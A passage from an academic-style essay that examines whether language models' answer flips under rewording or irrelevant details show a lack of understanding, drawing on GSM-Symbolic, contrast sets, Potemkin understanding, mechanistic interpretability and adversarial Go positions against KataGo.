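
Neither test quite fits the experiment. The original score is uncertain, as the critics say, but both sets use the same 100 problems, so luck in the choice of problems should mostly cancel out. A better comparison treats the original test as one more draw from the same templates and measures how far its score is from the average of the other 50. GPT-4o-mini's original score is 1.6 standard deviations above that average, which is unremarkable. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, scored 3.3 standard deviations above its average on the original. Some weaker models therefore very probably did worse on the new questions, while the strongest models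 dropped little or not at all.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also point out that 21 of the 25 models scored on the high side with the original questions. If the models were independent, this would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. But all the models answered the same original questions, so a slightly easy set would raise every score. There also seem to be fewer than 25 separate results. Five pairs of base and fine-tuned models have exactly the same average and spread on the new questions, which suggests that some entries were copied.

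### When irrelevant details enter the calculation

The drops in the last column of the table are much too large for this dispute to matter. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

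The two models came from different companies but made the same mistake, which is more informative than the fact that both were wrong. In ordinary textbook problems, nearly every number is needed, and a phrase about some items being different often signals a subtraction. A rule that uses every number therefore works well on the training data but fails when a problem includes an irrelevant one, as the feature reading would predict. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest a similar cause. When they gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, Llama3-8B did no better, but some other models improved a lot.

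Some of the added clauses can be interpreted another way. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but people might wonder why it is mentioned. Other errors are clear. For example, when a question gave current prices and added that they had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview reduced the current prices by 10%. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from ambiguity.

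*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which reruns the test on 2026 models, notes that people still commonly cite the original paper, but the original scores describe models from 2024. Even among those models, the score on questions with an irrelevant clause added rises from 18.0% for the weakest to 77.4% for the strongest. *Humanity's First Exam* gives a rough idea of how current models do on easy text questions. At most 27% of models' wrong answers on it came from questions without images. If that share also holds for Astra, it gets at most about 1.4% of the text questions wrong on a single try, even though the seed questions were selected because older models had failed on them.

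### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits, which usually changed the correct answer, to test questions from ten language datasets. Models' accuracy was up to 25% lower on the edited questions than on the originals. The models had evidently learned patterns that usually predicted the answer in the original dataset but didn't depend on the detail that determined it.

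They also counted how often a model got every question in a set right. This measure needs a chance baseline too. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, gets both questions in a pair right only 81% of the time, even if the edited detail causes no special difficulty. Researchers use minimal pairs with the same structure to locate circuits, but they also check which components respond to the edit.

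*Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) applies the idea to mathematics by adding a logical trap to a problem, such as a contradiction that makes it unsolvable. The models had the knowledge they needed to handle the traps but didn't apply it unprompted. In the comparison with people, each participant got only two problems, because anyone who notices one trap starts looking for others. Solved trap problems in a model's prompt could change its score for a similar reason, so researchers should ask each question in a fresh conversation.

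### What a falling flip rate would show

A model's answers can become more consistent without any change to its internal structure. Suppose it gives one single-token answer with probability 80% and another with probability 20%. Halving the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens, changes these probabilities to 94% and 6%. Two runs then disagree 11% of the time instead of 32%, although the weights and activations are the same. Taking the majority of five answers sampled at the original temperature has nearly the same effect.

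A drop in sensitivity to rewording that remains under greedy decoding, with one answer per question, is more interesting but could still have several causes. Developers may have trained the model on many paraphrases, which teaches it to ignore wording. More training may have widened the gap between the top two logits, so that the same disturbance no longer changes which one is larger. A model that reasons at length may also notice and correct its mistakes, so rewording may still disturb its reasoning without changing the final answer.

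All four readings are compatible with such a fall, because better training could have removed any of the causes they propose. The fall alone therefore gives little reason to favor one reading over another.

Experiments that change one possible cause at a time would tell us more. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, adding irrelevant numbers for only one copy. If only that copy stopped subtracting the small kiwis, the result would strongly support the feature reading. Patching could then show whether that copy no longer computes the subtraction, or computes it but doesn't use the result.

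Falling flip rates are good evidence against the claim that networks of this kind must be fragile. If the same basic architecture reaches low flip rates on fresh questions, the earlier brittleness came from the training, the data or the size of the models. But this evidence covers only flips that turn up without a deliberate search. Suppose one rewording in a thousand changes a model's answer to some question. A test with four rewordings will include one that does about 0.4% of the time, while an attacker who can try 5,000 will find one more than 99% of the time.

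### Memorised questions

Public test questions often end up in training data, which can make a model look more or less brittle than it is. A model that has memorised a question may recognise any paraphrase of it and give the stored answer each time. Its flip rate will be close to zero, but the test hasn't measured how it solves problems. When the numbers in the question change, the model has to work out the answer, and it may fail. This flip comes from switching from recall to calculation, which may be just as unreliable with the original numbers, so it can be mistaken for sensitivity to numbers.

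Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest memorisation as one explanation for the higher scores on original questions. Another possible explanation is harder arithmetic, because their new questions have more three-digit answers. They tested arithmetic separately and found that models such as Gemma2-9B had no difficulty with three-digit addition and multiplication. But even a 1% chance of error at each of four steps lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which is as much as many of the drops from original to new questions.

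Wrong answers can help separate the two explanations. A model that relies on memory should sometimes give the original question's answer after the numbers have changed, whereas arithmetic slips should produce answers close to the new correct one. Researchers could also write entirely new problems of the same difficulty. A model that does equally well on old and new problems probably isn't relying on memory.

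Robustness tests can enter the training data too, and training on one can raise a model's score on that test without making the model robust in general. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. The model became slightly better at such questions and worse at questions with two extra conditions. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* similarly found that fine-tuning on trap problems made models much better at them but could make the models worse at the original problems.

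Kelly and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing new seed questions and publishing only about a fifth of the set. Rojas reports that the other 432 questions remain private. Developers can still train on similar questions, so even a private test needs new kinds of question from time to time.

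## What flips imply for claims that a model understands

Critics of neural networks often treat output flips as proof that a model doesn't understand its subject. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands a subject answers two questions alike when the relevant facts are alike.
2. The model answers two such questions differently.
3. So the model doesn't understand the subject.

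*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal of arguing from a model's failures to its lack of an ability with the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor would start to suspect cheating or memorised questions. The paper states the argument more cautiously, claiming only that a failure lowers our confidence that the model has an ability. This version seems right, because the strict one needs premises that are hard to defend.

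### Testing the premises

Taken literally, the first premise is false of people. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same average result. When the experimenters instead said that 400 of the 600 would die under the programme, most preferred the gamble. The facts were the same, but few would conclude that these people can't understand the numbers.

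A weaker premise is that someone who understands a subject rarely flips. Suppose a system that understands flips on 2% of reworded questions, and a system that doesn't understand flips on 30%. One flip on a randomly chosen question then multiplies the odds against understanding by 15. A flip found by searching for one barely changes the odds, because a long enough search will find a flip in almost any system.

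Whether the second premise holds depends on the model and the subject. The best current models answer most easy questions correctly however the questions are worded, so the premise is false in those cases. The premise also requires the relevant facts to be the same in both questions, which may be unclear when an added clause seems like a hint.

Even if both premises hold, "doesn't understand" could mean several things. Among pupils learning to compare decimals, one might have no understanding and always pick the number with more digits. Another might understand partially and be right only when both numbers have the same number of decimal places, so that the errors depend on the decimals themselves. A third might understand decimals but apply that understanding unreliably, making errors because of things unrelated to decimals, such as a layout that makes 9.11 look like a software version.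 Llama's error with 9.8 and 9.11 looks more like the third pupil's, because it disappeared when the layout changed.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a limit of another kind. It tested models on chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations, presenting each problem in two versions. For chains of up to 128 items, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were at least 94.0% accurate, and they got both versions of a problem right or both wrong at least 87.9% of the time. With 1,024 items, accuracy fell to 77.5% and 76.0%, and they got only one version right in about a third of the pairs. Since the models handled chains of 128 items well, "no understanding" describes these results poorly. They might have learned a method that only works up to a certain length, or a sound method that they carry out less reliably as the chain grows.

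### Buckner on patterns that people can't see

The argument also assumes that the flipped answer reveals a defect in the model. Buckner (2020) questions this assumption in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, using an old puzzle about prediction.

The puzzle comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours after *t*. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would also have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue before *t* or bleen after it". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we already use it to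 classify things, and that this could be a historical accident.

The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped human perception to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust them. But he also expected mature sciences to replace this innate sense of similarity with whatever categories made their theories most successful.

Buckner applies Quine's answer to neural networks. The answer gives us a reason to trust the patterns we notice, but not to think that we notice every useful one. The retraining experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that we don't, since some patterns invisible to people predict the labels of new photographs. Such patterns might also help explain why networks do so well at Go or at predicting how proteins fold. A network that disagrees with people about an image may therefore be responding to something real, and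 the disagreement alone isn't evidence against the network.

A pattern can be real and useful but still mislead. Buckner uses "artefact" to mean a systematic pattern that an instrument or processing method creates as it interacts with the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. Unlike a training artefact, it needn't be an accident, and could appear in every network of a certain kind. One of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we add up smooth waves to approximate a sudden step, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the step's height right beside the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height there, so whether we should use it depends on what we want to know.

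Buckner concludes that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce to decide which patterns to trust. One suggestion is to train networks of different designs on the same data, since a pattern they all find is less likely to be an artefact of one design. This test isn't conclusive, because different designs may share an artefact.

The main objection to Buckner's argument is that a predictive pattern may be the wrong one for the task. In protein folding, a laboratory can measure the structure and check whether an unfamiliar pattern gave the right answer. In photo labeling, the right answer is whatever people would call the thing in the picture. A fine texture that accompanies cats in 95% of the training photographs is real evidence of a cat, but a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone alters that texture. The label depends on the visible animal, so a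 network that gives more weight to the texture is weighting the evidence wrongly. Buckner's argument counters the charge that the network learned only noise, but the network's answer is still wrong.

Buckner also overstates two points. The paper equates "non-robust" with "incomprehensible to humans", but people could still understand a fragile pattern. It also denies that the features behind adversarial examples are just quirks of one training set, but Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't transfer between models, are exceptions and reflect no hidden insight.

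### Performance and competence

A model might also give a wrong answer despite being able to give the right one. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, build on Firestone's account and note that competence and good performance can each occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite knowing the material. To avoid assuming that models have knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions.

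They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's competence:

- **Extra demands of the test.** Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" is a better sentence than "every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. The probabilities often reveal better grammar than the answers do, because the question also requires the model to make an explicit judgement.
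- **Too little computation.** One experimental model can refine its activations repeatedly before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds "glow sticks".
- **Interference.** A network can learn a general method of addition and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier disrupt the result.

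If every wrong answer can be blamed on poor performance, nothing could ever show that a model lacks competence. To count as evidence, an explanation of this kind has to identify the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed on new questions once it is gone. A bare claim that something must have interfered can't be tested, but the explanation in the glow-stick case can, because extra rounds give the model more time without new information about jars.

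Removing an obstacle can also give the model part of the answer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a dispute over tests in which a model must work out what somebody believes. In the usual version, a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still said the person believed it held chocolate. Pi and colleagues replied that the model may represent beliefs well enough but not realise that people can see into a transparent bag. When they stated such facts explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

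Whether this excuses the failure depends on what we mean by understanding other minds. If that includes knowing when someone can see something, the extra sentence supplied part of the ability being tested. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. We have to decide which details belong to an ability before we can say that a failure counts against it.

### Holding people to the same standard

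Comparisons can also favour people without anyone noticing. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models saw no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons.

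*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other systems against an inflated picture of human competence. Someone with this habit might demand near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring the mistakes people make.

Illusions are a good test of whether we apply the same standard to people and models. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or small language models often made the same mistake. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a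 learned answer before the details have any effect.

A follow-up question can show whether the knowledge is missing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" even though they can say that Noah built it, so they failed to apply knowledge they had. If a model that flips also gets the relevant fact right when asked directly, the flip is evidence that it applies its knowledge unreliably, not that it lacks the knowledge.

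*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes an error that knowledge may cause. Models had to detect faults in technical definitions, and every model missed 69 of them. In 62 of these, part of the definition was missing. One model, Opus-4.6-R, accepted an incomplete definition while supplying the missing part in its reasoning. It evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't detect the omission, much as people who know the story of Noah often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark.

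Judging models and people by the same standard doesn't excuse every error a model makes, though. A model's mistake can resemble a person's but have a different cause, and Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable than models to the altered surgeon riddle. It is harder to argue that a model understands when it makes errors that no person would make.

### Potemkin understanding

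In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) built a theory around such errors. They named the problem after the fake villages that supposedly consisted only of façades. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, and a good exam rules all of these out.

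They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant example valid (1) or invalid (0), with $f^*$ as the correct one. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of examples such that any human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ is correct everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S, \qquad \text{but } f \ne f^*.$$

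The model passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, and then misapplies the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then correctly classified its own words as not rhyming.

To measure how common this is, they used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The rates below cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

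| Task | Reported Potemkin rate | Range across models | Share of answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

The classification rate is double the error rate, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. These are substantial failures, but the seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

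The theory also needs evidence about people, and the study is weaker there. It had no comparison group of people who could define the concepts and then attempted the same tasks. Instead, Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such errors. That is convincing for a failed rhyme, but less so for a mistake about whether a Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy. Students can also recite definitions they can't use, in which case a definition isn't a keystone even for people.

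In tests, a stricter keystone that required correct classifications as well as the definition helped only modestly. However, a model counted as understanding the concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass this test only 35% of the time.

In a further experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. The average incoherence score was 0.22, meaning the judgement contradicted the earlier answer 11% of the time. For GPT-4o, the rate was 32%. Mancoridis and colleagues infer that the models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. But many people can recognise a bad rhyme and still struggle to write a good one, so some of the contradictions may only show that producing an example is harder than judging it. Incoherence also fits their definition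 badly, because the definition gives each model a single interpretation $f$, which a model that contradicts itself doesn't have.

Later reviews draw milder conclusions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers these results alongside the reversal curse, in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. It describes models' understanding as real but uneven, and tied to the statistics of their training data. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, because they can generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but that they lack human-like, experiential understanding. Keller and Eisenmann warn against dismissing understanding just because the training objective is simple. Partial or unreliable understanding fits the failures better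 than no understanding, but researchers usually have to look inside the model to tell which of the two a given failure reflects.

### Criteria inside the network

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose criteria for doing so. They start from a common view in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels:

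- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responds most strongly only when the bridge is present. When researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects facts and can keep track of changes. Othello-GPT saw only lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet linear probes could read the state of every square from its activations almost perfectly. When researchers changed a disc in this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
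- **Principled understanding** replaces memorised cases with a rule that covers them all. A small network learned a kind of addition in which the numbers return to 0 after 112. It memorised its training examples first, but after about 10,000 passes through them it could also do sums it had never seen. It had learned to treat numbers as rotations of a circle, so that 55 steps followed by 71 more end at 13.

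The evidence for these examples varies in strength. The researchers amplified the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. As with Makelov and colleagues' patches, this shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it that way. The Othello experiment is more convincing because it produced a board that could occur in the game and predicted which moves would follow.

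A flip is a real failure, but it doesn't rule out understanding of this kind. Networks run good and bad mechanisms side by side, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix", and the flip happens when a cruder mechanism overrides a sound one. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb are good enough by then. In another model, researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if one premise is that all vegetations are institutions. People show a similar bias.

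This lets researchers test for "unreliably applied understanding" by finding the sound mechanism and showing what overrides it. They still have to decide how often the sound mechanism must determine the output before the model counts as understanding the subject. Beckmann and Queloz think that models can have some understanding and still not deserve the trust we'd give a person with the same understanding, which seems reasonable when the sound mechanism is often overridden.

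### A Go program and two irrelevant stones

The board game Go is a useful test case because it has winners and losers, so the right answer doesn't depend on human labels. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Leading programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that simulates what might happen next.

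Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go positions in which adding one or two irrelevant stones made a program choose a losing move. They used a version of KataGo with 800 simulations per move as a referee. A stone counted as irrelevant if its effect on the referee's estimated chance of winning was within 10 percentage points of the effect of passing. The program's new move had to lower that chance by at least 50 points, while its original move had to remain good.

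In one position, KataGo correctly chose a move that would capture a large group of white stones. With two more stones in unimportant places, it chose to save four black stones instead, a mistake that even amateurs could see.

The table gives the share of 19 games in which the attack found at least one such position for KataGo:

| Simulations per move | One stone added | Up to two stones added |
|---|---|---|
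| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The attack found these flips by searching for them, so the percentages greatly overstate how often KataGo would blunder in ordinary play. With 50 simulations, the attack made KataGo evaluate about 89,500 positions per game on average and succeeded roughly once per 130,000 positions. The failures are still informative because three amateur players who checked a sample quickly recognised 90% of the added stones as irrelevant. They also identified every sampled mistake by networks playing without search, and 70% of those by programs with search.

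The network's input includes the order of recent moves, and Lan and colleagues noticed that many attacks seemed to work because the programs relied too heavily on the last one. In the example above, the network chose the right move if white's move next to the fight came last. When the researchers averaged the network's suggestions over the real order of moves and a rearranged one, the success rate of attacks with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. In real games, the next important move is often near the last one, so relying on the last move is useful there, but it makes the network vulnerable to added stones.

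Applied to this case, the positions lead to different verdicts:

| Position | Verdict on KataGo | Internal evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness argument | It doesn't understand the fight that it misplays | A correct assessment of the fight survives inside the network after the stones appear |
| Buckner | It may be following a real pattern, but one that is wrong for this position | The flip exploits a quirk of one network that predicts nothing in real games |
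| Performance and competence | It can judge the fight but needs more search or a less misleading record of moves | No part of the network tracks whether the white stones can escape |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Winning games doesn't show that it understands Go as a human winner would | None, since their definition refers only to answers |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Undecided until researchers find the mechanism | A circuit that works out captures, or proof that only rules of thumb are at work |

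These moves lose, which matters for Buckner's argument because a strange move that won would support the idea that the program had detected something people miss.

In the example, the evidence so far suggests that the network has some understanding but applies it unreliably, because it could find the right move with nearly the same stones on the board. To check this, researchers could train a probe to read whether a group can escape capture, and test it after adding the stones. If the probe still gave the right answer, they could patch in the activations that represent the last move and see whether the network chose the right move again. The critics' verdict would look much stronger if the network's assessment of the group changed with every irrelevant stone.

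### Why consistent answers aren't proof

Neither a flip nor consistent answers can prove whether a model understands. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. Such a machine could give the same correct answer to every rewording of a question, and would fail only on questions that the table left out.

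A model can also be consistent because it repeats the same mistake. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that weak models were sometimes more consistent because they gave the same wrong answer to both versions of a problem. Researchers therefore have to judge correctness and consistency together.

Even perfect scores on every possible question aren't always enough to show that a model understands. The small network that learned addition on a circle can be given only 12,769 different sums. Another network could memorise all the answers, so no test within that task could tell the two apart. Researchers found the circular method by examining the network's weights and activations.
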